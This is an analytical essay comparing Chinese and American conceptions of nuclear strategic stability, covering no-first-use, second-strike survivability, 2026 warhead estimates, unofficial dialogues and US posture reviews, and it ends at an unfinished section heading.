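# Chinese conceptions of strategic stability and the failure of US–China nuclear convergence

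## Nuclear stability, vulnerability and the forces involved

American and Chinese specialists use the nuclear policy term "strategic stability" in different senses. In American usage it means a condition in which neither side has reason to strike first or engage in an arms race, while in much Chinese usage it means a balance in the whole relationship between two countries. Experts from the United States and China, sometimes joined by officials, have discussed the subject for two decades without agreeing on a definition or establishing a lasting official dialogue.

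Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump used the term without defining it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their declaration, they "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks. Perkovich (2022) had already complained, in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, that neither Beijing nor Washington had said what it meant by stability. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, he suspected that senior officials of the two countries had never discussed the question.

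### Who gains by striking first

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from doing something by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. With nuclear weapons the threat is usually retaliation, and it works only if the opponent cannot remove it by attacking first. So strategists care about second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. This depends less on the size of an arsenal than on what would be left after the attack. Some launchers have to survive, leaders have to be able to send them an order, and the warheads have to get past any missile defence systems, which try to intercept missiles or their warheads in flight.

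Suppose that two countries without this ability each have ten missiles in ten silos, that each missile carries ten warheads, and that two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. Whichever country fires first can destroy the other's entire force with the twenty warheads on two of its missiles. It then has eighty warheads left and the other has none. This is dangerous even if neither government wants a war. Each can see that the other would gain by firing first, and knows that the other sees the same, so in a bad enough crisis firing first begins to seem safer than waiting.

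If each missile instead carried a single warhead, an attacker would have to use all ten of its missiles to destroy five silos, and would then face five surviving missiles with none of its own left. The two forces would be as evenly matched as before, but most of the incentive to strike first would be gone.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that one missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, and that leaders who fear such an attack may feel pressed to launch before they lose their weapons. For decades, Russia and the United States have given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert.

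Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels it must use nuclear weapons first. A conventional war can also create pressure to use them first. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues (2026) assume in *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* that roughly a third of its 300 launchers have a nuclear mission. An American commander who bombed DF-26 units to stop conventional strikes might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders would have to guess whether an attack on their deterrent had begun. Specialists call this problem entanglement. Perkovich extends the concept to command and communication systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, where even cyber espionage could look like preparation for an attack.

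Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons in answer to the other side's forces. Measures that improve crisis stability can weaken it. A country in the invented example might respond to its weakness by building a hundred more silos and putting missiles in them. Its rival could no longer hope to disarm it with a few missiles, so a crisis would be safer, but the rival would probably want more missiles of its own. Perkovich thinks that China's buildup should ease its fear of an American first strike, but he also describes American and allied leaders who see the buildup as a possible sign of offensive intentions. Kristensen and Korda think that the wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason why nuclear-armed states modernise their forces. If they are right, much arms racing comes from governments trying to protect the forces they already have.

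### Why secure retaliation on both sides came to look desirable

During the Cold War, American strategists concluded that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union could also be sure of retaliating against a nuclear attack. A country with a secure nuclear force can treat a strange radar signal as a possible mistake, because it will still be able to hit back if the signal turns out to be real. If it expects to lose its weapons, it has to consider launching them on the first warning. It also has strong reason to build more, and with enough money and industry it can usually add warheads faster than its opponent can find ways to stop them. Trying to escape retaliation was therefore likely to produce a more nervous enemy with a larger arsenal, and little added safety. The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this reasoning in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile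 Treaty and limited their own missile defences. The United States left the treaty thirty years later. Some American officials and scholars never accepted the argument, and have continued to favour nuclear superiority or forces that could limit the damage from an enemy's strike by destroying its weapons first.

Two countries are mutually vulnerable when both have a secure second strike, so that each can retaliate against the other whatever the other does. Perkovich's definition also requires that the damage outweigh, for each side, the territory or other stakes in the conflict. The two sides may not care equally about those stakes, and a count of surviving warheads does not capture the difference. If one government would risk its existence over a piece of territory and the other would not, the same exposure to attack will restrain them differently, and the government that cares more may expect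 the other to back down. Taiwan is the obvious concern. Perkovich concedes that no definition removes this problem or stops a leader from believing that a small nuclear strike would end a war rather than widen it.

His definition of strategic stability is also wider than the usual American one, which he gives as "the mutually recognized absence of incentives to initiate nuclear use". He suggests that a comprehensive version could include an American commitment not to seek regime change in China, a Chinese commitment not to change the status quo in Taiwan by force, and rules of conduct for ships in disputed waters. The broad reading therefore has at least one American advocate, so the disagreement is not simply between Americans and Chinese.

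### Warheads in 2026

Analysts count nuclear warheads in three ways, which press reports often mix up. The total inventory includes every intact warhead, even retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile includes only those that the armed forces hold for use. Deployed warheads are the part of the stockpile on missiles or at bases with operational aircraft, and the rest is in storage. The figures below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has since updated for 2026.

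| Country | Total inventory | Military stockpile | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |

The size of the American lead over China depends on which warheads are counted. The United States has about eight times as many by total inventory, six times as many by stockpile and more than fifty times as many by deployed warheads. The Indian newspaper Mint, repeating figures from CNN, compared about 5,000 American warheads with roughly 600 Chinese ones, but the American figure includes some 1,342 weapons awaiting dismantlement. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, published just before the Shenzhen summit, is a better guide because it gives the three measures separately.

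The location of warheads also matters for a second strike. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, the FAS team's annual survey, puts about 970 deployed American warheads on submarines, 400 on land-based missiles, 300 at bomber bases in the United States and about 100 at bases in Europe. By this count, more than half are at sea, where they are hardest for an attacker to find. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. China relies much more heavily on land-based missiles. The FAS team assigns 509 of China's 620 warheads to them, 72 to submarines, 20 to bombers and 19 to weapons that have yet to enter service.

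Nearly all of these Chinese warheads are stored separately from their missiles. This makes a surprise attack difficult for China, which should reassure Washington, but it also gives Beijing reason to worry that an attacker could destroy the warheads before they reach their launchers. Russia and the United States own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda believe are on high alert worldwide.

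The American warhead figure is the most reliable because the US government declassified the size of its stockpile, which was 3,748 warheads in September 2023. Russia's warheads are harder to count because it last released treaty data on its deployed forces in 2022, and New START, the treaty that required the data, expired in February 2026. In March 2026 US Strategic Command put the Russian total at about 4,600 warheads, about 200 more than the FAS estimate.

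Zhang (2026) notes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, which has more than doubled since 2019. The Pentagon puts it in the "low 600s". In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the Pentagon's count from the forces they can observe unless they assigned up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Their own figure of 620 must therefore include many warheads for missiles that China is still fielding. Without those 160, China would have about 460 warheads, and the American stockpile would be eight times as large instead of six. This uncertainty is considerable, but it is much smaller than the gap between the two stockpiles.

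The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is less certain. It rests partly on US intelligence reports about missile units on exercise and partly on private remarks by US officials, who suggest that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear weapons. SIPRI gives the same number, but Kristensen and Korda write the SIPRI chapter and also lead the FAS estimates, so the two sources are not independent.

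### Three kinds of dialogue

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments and can commit them, as in the arms-control consultations between the United States and China in November 2023. In Track 1.5, officials join unofficial talks in a private capacity, usually alongside academics and retired officers, and can try out an idea without making it their government's position. Track 2 is for non-officials only.

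*Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) describes a five-day Track 2 meeting in July 2025, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences organised with a Harvard research project. The participants discussed China's nuclear modernisation, American plans for the Golden Dome missile-defence system, and the recent American and Israeli strikes on Iran. They agreed that the two countries needed more communication, including between their armed forces, and also discussed advance notice of missile launches. The American delegation then met staff at the US embassy in Beijing and later briefed two State Department offices in Washington.

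Track 2 meetings are supposed to have an effect through those briefings, which are also their weak point because someone has to carry the message to people with authority, and those people have to be interested in it. Perkovich thought it possible that, after many Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings, China's top leaders had still not heard exactly what the United States had in mind. He also cited informed observers who believed that Washington itself had not decided. The format also limits what the record can prove. A Chinese professor's remark at a Track 2 meeting is good evidence of what Chinese specialists find reasonable to say to Americans, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese leadership or armed forces have decided.

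The reasoning about first strikes is not especially hard to follow, and American and Chinese specialists have had twenty years to discuss it, so it is puzzling that they did not at least agree on what stability means. The reason could be translation, the gap between the two arsenals, what each government wanted from the talks, or domestic politics, and each would call for a different remedy.

Chinese military researchers have warned that American advances in artificial intelligence could make China's missiles easier to find and destroy, according to *Страх в Китай* (2026) ("Fear in China"), a Bulgarian outlet's summary of New York Times reporting. The larger question is whether Washington and Beijing can agree on limits for AI itself when long discussion did not produce a shared idea of nuclear stability. If they failed because they misunderstood each other, clearer definitions might help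 with AI. If China held back because it saw American proposals as a way of preserving an American lead, much will depend on who leads in AI and by how much.

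## China's case: retaliation only, and no stability built on American advantage

When China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, its government promised never to be the first to use one. Chinese officials and specialists build most of their case on this no-first-use (NFU) pledge. They argue that China needs only enough weapons to retaliate, and that such a force endangers no one who doesn't attack China with nuclear weapons. They also argue that relations with the United States cannot be stable while Washington is trying to take away China's ability to retaliate.

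Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese major general, explains the origins of China's no-first-use pledge in Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), a collection of essays by Chinese specialists. The United States had seriously considered nuclear strikes on China in several early Cold War crises, when China could not retaliate. Mao Zedong decided in January 1955 to build the bomb, but in the mid-1960s the new force was still fragile and other governments were wary of it. By renouncing first use, China eased some of that suspicion and could challenge Washington to make the same promise. Pan thinks Mao may also have expected the two superpowers to tolerate a Chinese force that did not compete with theirs. Pan also traces the pledge to Sun Tzu and Chinese strategic culture, but his strategic argument is more persuasive because a government has good reason to keep a promise that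 serves its interests.

China gives up little by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first if it can survive a conventional war without them. Mao's generation believed it could, according to Pan, because an invader would have to fight a mobilised population across a vast country. Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University and co-editor of the collection, adds that nuclear-armed states have accepted setbacks in conventional wars rather than use nuclear weapons to reverse them. If no country dares to use them first anyway, the pledge hardly restricts China.

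China's official statements of its nuclear policy have changed much less than its nuclear force. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who took part in unofficial nuclear talks with China from 2004 to 2019, describes the 2006 defence white paper as the first with some nuclear content (Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*). In its defence white papers, the government said its nuclear strategy aimed to "deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons" against China. The 2019 edition gave little detail, mentioning only that the DF-26 missile had entered service (Federation of American Scientists (2019), *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*).

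*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) stated the same aim in nearly the same words and promised NFU "at any time and under any circumstances". It also listed other signs of restraint: none of the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has carried out fewer nuclear tests, and China keeps no nuclear weapons abroad and offers no other country nuclear protection. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, this was the government's first statement on nuclear policy since the rapid growth of its forces became public. The white paper still did not say how many warheads China has.

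### How a small force answers a nuclear threat

Suppose a country with nuclear weapons tells a country without them to give up an island or lose a city. The threat is believable because the stronger country could carry it out without fear of a nuclear reply. If the weaker country had a few nuclear missiles that an attacker could not be sure of destroying, the stronger country would have to weigh the island against one or more of its own cities, and few governments would make that exchange. The threat would then be hard to believe, and the weaker country could refuse the demand without matching its rival's arsenal or having a way to win a nuclear war.

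In the unofficial talks, Chinese participants called this retaliation-only approach "counter-deterrence" because they disliked the word "deterrence", which has a more coercive sense in Chinese usage. Pan says China would retaliate by aiming its missiles at several large cities in the attacking country, and he expects this prospect to prevent the attack.

By this reasoning, the size of the American arsenal matters little. In the early meetings, Roberts found his Chinese counterparts untroubled by overwhelming American nuclear superiority, because they were confident that Washington would expect retaliation, even if it came late. They worried much more about missile defence and precise long-range conventional weapons, which could intercept or destroy the few missiles China would need. They pointed out that the official dictionary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces,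 defines parity as mutual vulnerability and does not require equal numbers.

Chinese specialists disagreed about how much retaliation is enough. Li wrote in 2016 that about a hundred surviving weapons would do damage any rival would find unacceptable. But China had only about 200 weapons for decades, according to *Chinese Nuclear Policy* (2024), a set of lecture slides by Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment. Half of them would have had to survive an American attack to meet Li's standard, and Li has since written that the early force could hardly count on surviving. China seems to have relied instead on American doubt that an attack would destroy every missile. Roberts heard Chinese participants argue over whether China had to be able to "rain thousands" of weapons on the United States or whether it was enough that one might get through. Such doubt is probably enough in peacetime, but in a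 desperate war an American president might be more willing to run a small risk of losing a city.

### What "lean and effective" requires

Chinese officials describe the force that follows from this reasoning as "lean and effective", meaning no larger than retaliation requires but capable of a secure second strike. In the 2025 white paper, the government said it was improving early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability.

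None of these improvements necessarily requires more warheads. China made its missiles harder to find by putting some on road vehicles and others on submarines. Li suggested that decoys, which make a defender waste interceptors, could let China counter American defences without building more missiles. He also described how China mastered neutron bomb technology, which produces a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, and then decided not to deploy it. Chinese leaders feared being surprised by a technology they did not understand, but in Li's account they could address that fear by understanding the technology without deploying it.

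NFU keeps the force small because retaliation requires fewer weapons than disarming an enemy. A country that wants to strike first and escape serious retaliation has to destroy its rival's weapons, and Li estimates that it may need several of its own to destroy each one. A country that plans only to retaliate can aim at cities, which are large and cannot move. Pan has argued that China would have to expand its arsenal greatly before it could abandon the pledge. Roberts accepts that the force he learned about in the talks was consistent with NFU, because a Chinese first strike would have used up scarce missiles and left the rest exposed to an enormous American counterattack.

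The pledge also allows China to keep its forces at low readiness. If commanders do not intend to fire until an enemy's weapons have landed, they can store most warheads away from the missiles, as China still does. Adam Mount, in a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2024), notes that this practice makes the force slower to use and easier to destroy. He treats China's acceptance of that risk as a signal of its commitment to NFU. A government secretly planning to strike first would have little reason to accept it.

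Mount adds that Washington now believes China keeps part of its force at higher readiness. Zhao also describes a move from low alert towards rapid response, and possibly towards launch on warning, which means firing back after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they arrive. Launch on warning would not break China's NFU pledge, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the sensors were wrong, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. Slow, separated forces protect against a false alarm in a way that the pledge does not.

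China's force is also harder to call lean now that it has some 620 warheads. Zhao records that official language had shifted to a "high-level strategic deterrent" system by 2021, although the government returned to "lean and effective" in the 2025 white paper. Li had prepared a defence of growth in 2016 by distinguishing between arms races driven by fear for one's own security and those driven by rivalry over world leadership. He wrote that China's promise never to join an arms race covers only the second kind. On that reading, China may respond to better American missile defences by deploying more missiles without breaking its promise.

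This is consistent, but it gives outsiders no way to tell when the force would stop being lean. Santoro and Gromoll, who had taken part in the same unofficial talks as Roberts, concluded in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) that China's minimum was "on a sliding scale" and depended on what the United States did.

### The 2008 disclosure and the doubts about NFU

In 2008 Roberts and the other American participants learned that China had held a high-level review of NFU. The leadership had considered whether to keep the pledge, drop it or attach conditions, because improvements in American forces were putting pressure on China's small arsenal. The Chinese side said that Communist Party leaders had kept the pledge and decided to address any loss of credibility first by improving the quality of the force, because they thought a large increase in numbers would contradict China's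 "peaceful rise". Santoro and Gromoll likewise report a wide-ranging debate in Beijing that left NFU central to nuclear doctrine, though the Chinese delegation gave no details.

These accounts agree, but they come from Americans who attended the same series of talks and knew only what Chinese participants chose to tell them. If they are accurate, they count against the view that NFU is only propaganda, since the leadership would probably not have needed a high-level review if it were. They also weaken Pan's claim about culture, because the leaders evidently treated the pledge as a policy they could change. The preference for quality over quantity has not lasted as well as the pledge. Roberts was already questioning in 2020 whether it still guided Chinese planning, and the arsenal has grown considerably since.

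One of the doubts behind the review was that American aircraft and missiles might destroy China's nuclear launchers with conventional weapons. China would be losing its ability to retaliate while its no-first-use (NFU) pledge barred it from a nuclear response. Some Chinese participants told the Americans that China could not keep the pledge in that situation. Chinese strategists also warned that if the United States struck China's strategic forces and command centres, even with conventional weapons, China would have to retaliate "with all it had". This warning is difficult to reconcile with a pledge that applies under any circumstances.

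Some Chinese participants asked whether the NFU pledge covered Taiwan at all, since Beijing considers the island part of China and not another country. The official wording makes no such exception, but Chinese experts have disagreed in public about whether NFU would hold in a war there. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons if the United States intervened. The journal China Security later took up the question in an issue titled *Opening the Debate on U.S.-China Nuclear Relations*. Pan criticised Zhu for failing to see the value of NFU. The scholar Shen Dingli thought it inconceivable that China would not use nuclear weapons if its conventional forces were devastated over Taiwan, although he also thought changing the pledge would do too much political damage. The older confidence in a people's war is little help here, because it assumes an invader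 on Chinese soil, and China could lose a war over Taiwan at sea.

American participants in the talks regarded NFU as a good policy for China, and certainly better than plans for fighting a limited nuclear war. But they gave it little weight as a basis for stability, because they saw it as a political statement that did not necessarily govern how China built or used its forces. They also saw it as unverifiable, since inspectors cannot check what a leader would decide in a war he was losing.

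Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general and another regular participant, answers in Roberts's collection that NFU both guides and constrains the size, deployment and maintenance of the force. She recalls that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether the pledge was genuine but still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Their position seems reasonable. When China had a small arsenal with its warheads in storage, outsiders could see that a Chinese first strike would be difficult and pointless. That evidence weakens as China adds warheads and makes more of them ready for use, even if its leaders have not changed their minds about the pledge.

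### Whose stability

In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Li Bin divides Chinese thinking about strategic stability into two schools. The holistic school, which he associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, defines stability as a sound overall relationship in which nuclear weapons are only one element. It is influential among diplomats and scholars of international relations. Li places himself and Lu Yin, a PLA colonel who has written widely on the subject, in a narrower school that defines stability much as Americans do. China's objections therefore do not all depend on a different definition.

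Those who take the holistic view suspect that "stability" means keeping the existing order. Chinese participants in the unofficial talks wondered whether the Americans who wanted "strategic stability" meant to preserve the status quo and hold back China's rise. They wanted to discuss how the United States would accommodate a more powerful China, and they did not think a relationship that denied China a larger role should be called stable. The Americans took this as a demand for a Chinese sphere of influence in Asia, which they were not prepared to grant.

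Li makes a similar complaint about nuclear forces in terms that Americans ought to recognise. If secure retaliation on both sides is stabilising, China makes the relationship more stable when it strengthens its weaker force. He thinks that some American experts object because they are used to superiority and do not consider how it affects stability. This is partly fair, since an agreement to freeze today's forces would preserve an American stockpile about six times the size of China's and make every Chinese addition look destabilising. But Li says less about how a Chinese buildup affects arms-race stability.

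The Chinese think Washington's real aim is what they call "absolute security", meaning safety from all retaliation. They see this aim in how American capabilities could work together. Nuclear weapons could destroy most of China's missiles in a first strike, precise conventional weapons could hit more, and missile defences could then intercept the survivors. The United States would be free to threaten China again, as it was in the 1950s.

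American officials long replied that their defences were too limited to stop a Chinese attack and were built against countries such as North Korea. Chinese analysts consider this beside the point, because a defence too small to stop China's whole force could still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Suppose China has 200 single-warhead missiles, and the United States has twenty interceptors and must use two against each warhead. If China fired everything, the interceptors could stop at most ten warheads and 190 would arrive. Under NFU, though, China would fire only after an American attack. If that attack had destroyed 95 per cent of its missiles, ten would remain, and the same twenty interceptors might stop them all.

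The Trump administration's announcement of Golden Dome in 2025 has made the American assurance harder to repeat. Li cites the analyst Guo Xiaobing, who called it the first time Washington had openly aimed its strategic defences at peer or near-peer competitors. Li says that from a Chinese perspective the United States has publicly abandoned strategic stability. In its 2025 white paper, the Chinese government accused "a certain country" of pursuing absolute security through Golden Dome, and complained of that country's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

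"Absolute security" is nevertheless an exaggeration. Li himself wrote in 2016 that the United States had never stopped trying to limit the damage from a nuclear attack but still could not do so thoroughly. He also describes a division among Americans, some of whom accept China's ability to retaliate as a fact. The phrase describes what one side of that debate wants better than it describes American policy as a whole. Chinese officers answer that they have to judge capabilities, since intentions can change quickly. That rule is sensible, but it also leads Americans to discount China's no-first-use policy.

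### Transparency and arms control

American officials have often asked China to say how many nuclear weapons it has and how many it plans to build. Chinese specialists reply that openness endangers the weaker side more. If an attacker knows that China has twenty missiles and has located twenty, it can hope to destroy them all. If China might have thirty, the attacker cannot be sure it has found every missile, and that doubt helps protect China's force. Li calls this "quantitative ambiguity" and says China had no other choice in the 1980s, when its long-range force was very small. The United States could publish its numbers at much less risk because nobody could expect to destroy its whole arsenal.

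In the talks Roberts describes, the Chinese side went further, arguing that the stronger power should be transparent first because a weak country has more to fear from hidden capabilities and intentions. They complained that Washington had never told them how much missile defence would be enough, or whether it accepted mutual vulnerability with China. Both were fair questions, and Roberts acknowledges that American policy left the second unresolved.

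The Chinese government offers openness about its intentions, which its 2025 white paper called the form of transparency with the most practical significance. The white paper described China's defensive strategy and NFU as the most practical measures available, and cited the advance notice China gave of an intercontinental missile test in September 2024. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control in 20 Years?*, thought the document would disappoint readers who wanted more detail on the arsenal, but that such detail was never likely.

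A statement of intentions is the part of nuclear policy that other states find hardest to check. Secrecy also has a disadvantage for China. Santoro and Gromoll observe that gaps in American policymakers' knowledge of Chinese forces encouraged them to plan for the worst. Li concedes that as American sensors improved, ambiguity alone could no longer protect the force, so China turned to mobile missiles and submarines. Each move of this kind should make it safer for China to disclose a total than it was when the arsenal was smallest and the case for secrecy strongest, because an attacker would still have to find the weapons.

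Chinese experts object to arms control on similar grounds. They regard it as a process for adversaries in a Cold War competition, which China refuses to join. They also say the duty to reduce falls on the United States and Russia, which together have about seventeen times as many warheads as China. They believe Washington helped defeat the Soviet Union by drawing it into an arms race, and some see American invitations to talks as an attempt to do the same to China. In the 2025 white paper, the government said all nuclear powers should join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe", after the largest holders had made drastic cuts, but it did not specify how large those cuts would have to be.

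Li raised a more technical difficulty in 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing China to join its negotiations with Russia over New START. He wrote that the treaty's counting rules could not apply to China's force and that American officials had not explained what would replace them. He was presumably thinking of the limit on deployed warheads, which would hardly have constrained a country that keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage. This is a better objection than the appeal to the Cold War because negotiators could address it.

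### Unequal forces and a promise among five

Li calls his preferred arrangement "asymmetric strategic stability". Under it, the United States would accept that China can retaliate and stop trying to limit the damage from retaliation. China would keep a smaller force, and the relationship could be stable without equal numbers. Li reasons that once each side is sure it can retaliate, more weapons bring it prestige but little safety. He wrote in 2020 that China had no plan to seek parity with the United States.

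Chinese participants put much the same idea to Santoro and Gromoll, asking Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, promise not to use nuclear weapons first and keep the effectiveness of its missile defences low. Yao argues that the two countries cannot copy the American relationship with Russia and should concentrate on assuring each other's survival and preventing crises. Lu Yin has called for "a new type of strategic stability based on a new security concept", which suggests that even specialists in the narrower school want something broader than the American model.

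The United States would give up less under this arrangement than it might seem. It would keep its lead in numbers and stop trying to escape retaliation, which Li thinks it cannot fully do anyway. It is less clear what China would give in return. Yao records that the Americans wanted China to declare a cap on the growth of its arsenal, which China has never done. Without a cap, Washington would be restraining its defences without knowing how large China's force would become. Li also recognises an American fear that a China secure from nuclear attack would use its conventional forces more aggressively. Chinese promises about nuclear numbers would not relieve that fear.

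The Chinese government's main proposal is a mutual no-first-use pledge among the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). China sent the other four a draft treaty in January 1994. Russia exchanged no-first-use pledges with China that year, but the United States agreed only to a joint declaration in 1998 that the two countries would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. In July 2024 China renewed the proposal in a working paper, asking the five to conclude a treaty or at least issue a political statement.

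Chinese specialists prefer to restrict the use of nuclear weapons first and reduce their number later, whereas American and Soviet arms control began with limits on weapons. If every nuclear power believed that the others would only retaliate, none would need forces for winning a nuclear war, and all could manage with fewer weapons.

Santoro and Gromoll consider the reasoning muddled. They argue that if China trusted an American pledge, it would not need to retaliate, and if it did not trust the pledge, it would gain nothing by asking for it. But a government can want a promise and still prepare for the other side to break it. Their suspicion that China also wants to weaken American alliances is better supported, because the Chinese government openly opposes extended deterrence, the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, in the same white paper that calls for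 mutual NFU. They also point out that an American pledge would not be credible unless the United States gave up its ability to strike first, which it would probably have to do together with Russia. In fifteen years of talks, the United States and China never discussed in detail which forces such an arrangement would allow.

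## The American case: reduce the risk of war without conceding vulnerability

American officials want to prevent a conventional war, most likely over Taiwan, from turning nuclear without either government planning it. Perkovich thinks this scenario drives nuclear worries in both capitals. To reduce the risk, Washington has asked China to disclose more about its forces and to hold regular talks on how the two countries would handle a crisis. But Washington has declined to say that it accepts American vulnerability to Chinese retaliation.

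Seeking talks with China is compatible with refusing to concede vulnerability because the United States has promised to defend its allies as well as itself. Talks could help prevent an unintended war, while uncertainty about how far Washington would go might deter Beijing from starting one deliberately.

### Secrecy and unplanned escalation

Governments order nuclear forces years before they need them, so they have to guess what their rivals will have by then. Suppose a country sees its rival digging 300 silos but cannot find out how many missiles they will hold or how many warheads each missile will carry. If a third of the silos receive a missile with one warhead, the rival gains 100 warheads. If every silo receives a missile with three, it gains 900. A planner who prepares for 100 and is wrong may need a decade to catch up, so he will probably prepare for closer to 900. The rival then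 sees the new weapons and adds more. If the rival honestly stated its planned total and was believed, both countries could avoid much of this expense.

Perkovich wants the two governments to at least tell each other about their existing and planned nuclear forces. He would also like them to verify some of each other's declarations without on-site inspections, which he considered infeasible in 2022.

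The Americans' concerns in the unofficial talks included China's budget, its deployments and the eventual size of its arsenal, according to Yao's list in Roberts's collection. The Americans also complained that China's integration of nuclear and conventional forces made it harder to tell which kind of warhead an incoming missile carried. In a war, American officers might have only minutes to decide.

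China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific on 6 July 2026. It had notified countries in the region, but several complained that the notice came too late. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group, the United States and 40 other countries then made a more modest request, for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, including the class of missile and its direction. The main international code on missile launches sets no such deadline, but the request seems reasonable. The usual Chinese objection, that openness endangers the weaker side, has little force here because advance notice of a test would not help an attacker find China's missiles.

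This objection has more force against requests for numbers and deployment plans. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, rejected any arms control that increased one country's security "at the expense of the security of others". Perkovich partly agrees. He writes that Washington has invited China to nuclear talks for decades without offering anything that would make them worthwhile, and has never shown interest in parity or in significant limits on its missile defences. The official who led the first Trump administration's effort to hold talks told China that a country wanting to be a great power had to reverse its nuclear buildup. Perkovich reports that Chinese audiences could barely hide their bitter amusement. He also doubts that the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty would vote for one that did not favour the United States.

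### China in the nuclear reviews

Since the Cold War, most new American administrations have produced a Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out the Pentagon's view of what nuclear weapons are for and which ones the country needs. In 2009 a task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that Washington had not decided whether to deter China, as it would a smaller Russia, or to build defences against it, as it would against a larger North Korea. The United States relies on deterrence against Russia, knowing that Russia can retaliate, but builds missile defences to try to prevent North Korea from being able to do so.

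The Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S.-China Strategic Security Relationship and the Nuclear Posture Review Report* interprets the Obama administration's 2010 review as a decision to treat China like Russia. The administration wrote that it must "continue to maintain stable strategic relationships with Russia and China". In its missile defence review that year, it said stability with China was as important as stability with other major powers.

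Chinese readers noticed that the Nuclear Posture Review paid more attention to China. Saalman (2011), in *China and the U.S. Nuclear Posture Review*, counted 36 mentions of the country, which had barely appeared in the previous review. But Chinese experts agreed, according to the Carnegie Moscow Center's summary of her paper, that the Americans had not fully defined what strategic stability meant for the two countries. A Chinese perspective from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) welcomed the description of China as a partner but predicted tension over the larger role the administration gave to missile defence and conventionally armed ballistic missiles. American officials could present this change as reduced reliance on nuclear weapons, but for China it meant that the United States would rely more on the weapons that most threatened China's ability to retaliate.

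The first Trump administration concentrated on limited nuclear war in its 2018 review. As evidence of American restraint, it said that the United States had deployed no new nuclear capabilities for over two decades (collected in Erickson 2018, *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*). But it also called for more low-yield weapons to show potential adversaries that they could gain nothing from a small nuclear strike (quoted in CSIS, *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*). The administration argued that this would make nuclear use less likely. An opponent who believes that Washington can answer a small strike only with an enormous one may doubt that it would answer at all. Chinese observers have long believed that the United States has plans for limited nuclear war, and low-yield weapons would also be useful for starting one.

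By 2022 the Biden administration expected the United States to face two major nuclear rivals by the 2030s. In its review, it offered China talks on crisis communication, risk reduction and eventual arms control. It later told the Pentagon to keep evaluating whether American forces needed to change, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Perkovich points out that if Washington decides it needs more weapons to deter Russia and China together than to deter either alone, it has to persuade each of them to accept a lower limit than its own.

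The second Trump administration decided not to write a new Nuclear Posture Review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in March 2026 that the 2018 document was sufficient, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reported. The administration instead set out its view of stability with China in the Pentagon's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026). There the Pentagon promised to seek wider communication with China's armed forces, aimed at "supporting strategic stability with Beijing" and at keeping incidents from escalating. It said it did not want to dominate China, only to prevent China from dominating the United States or its allies. It also promised to build Golden Dome and a strong defence along the island chain off China's coast.

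CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that the offer of military talks is one of the strategy's first practical steps on China. But Chinese officials were using the same vocabulary for something broader than military contacts when they called in July 2026 for a relationship based on "constructive strategic stability".

### Allies and the option of first use

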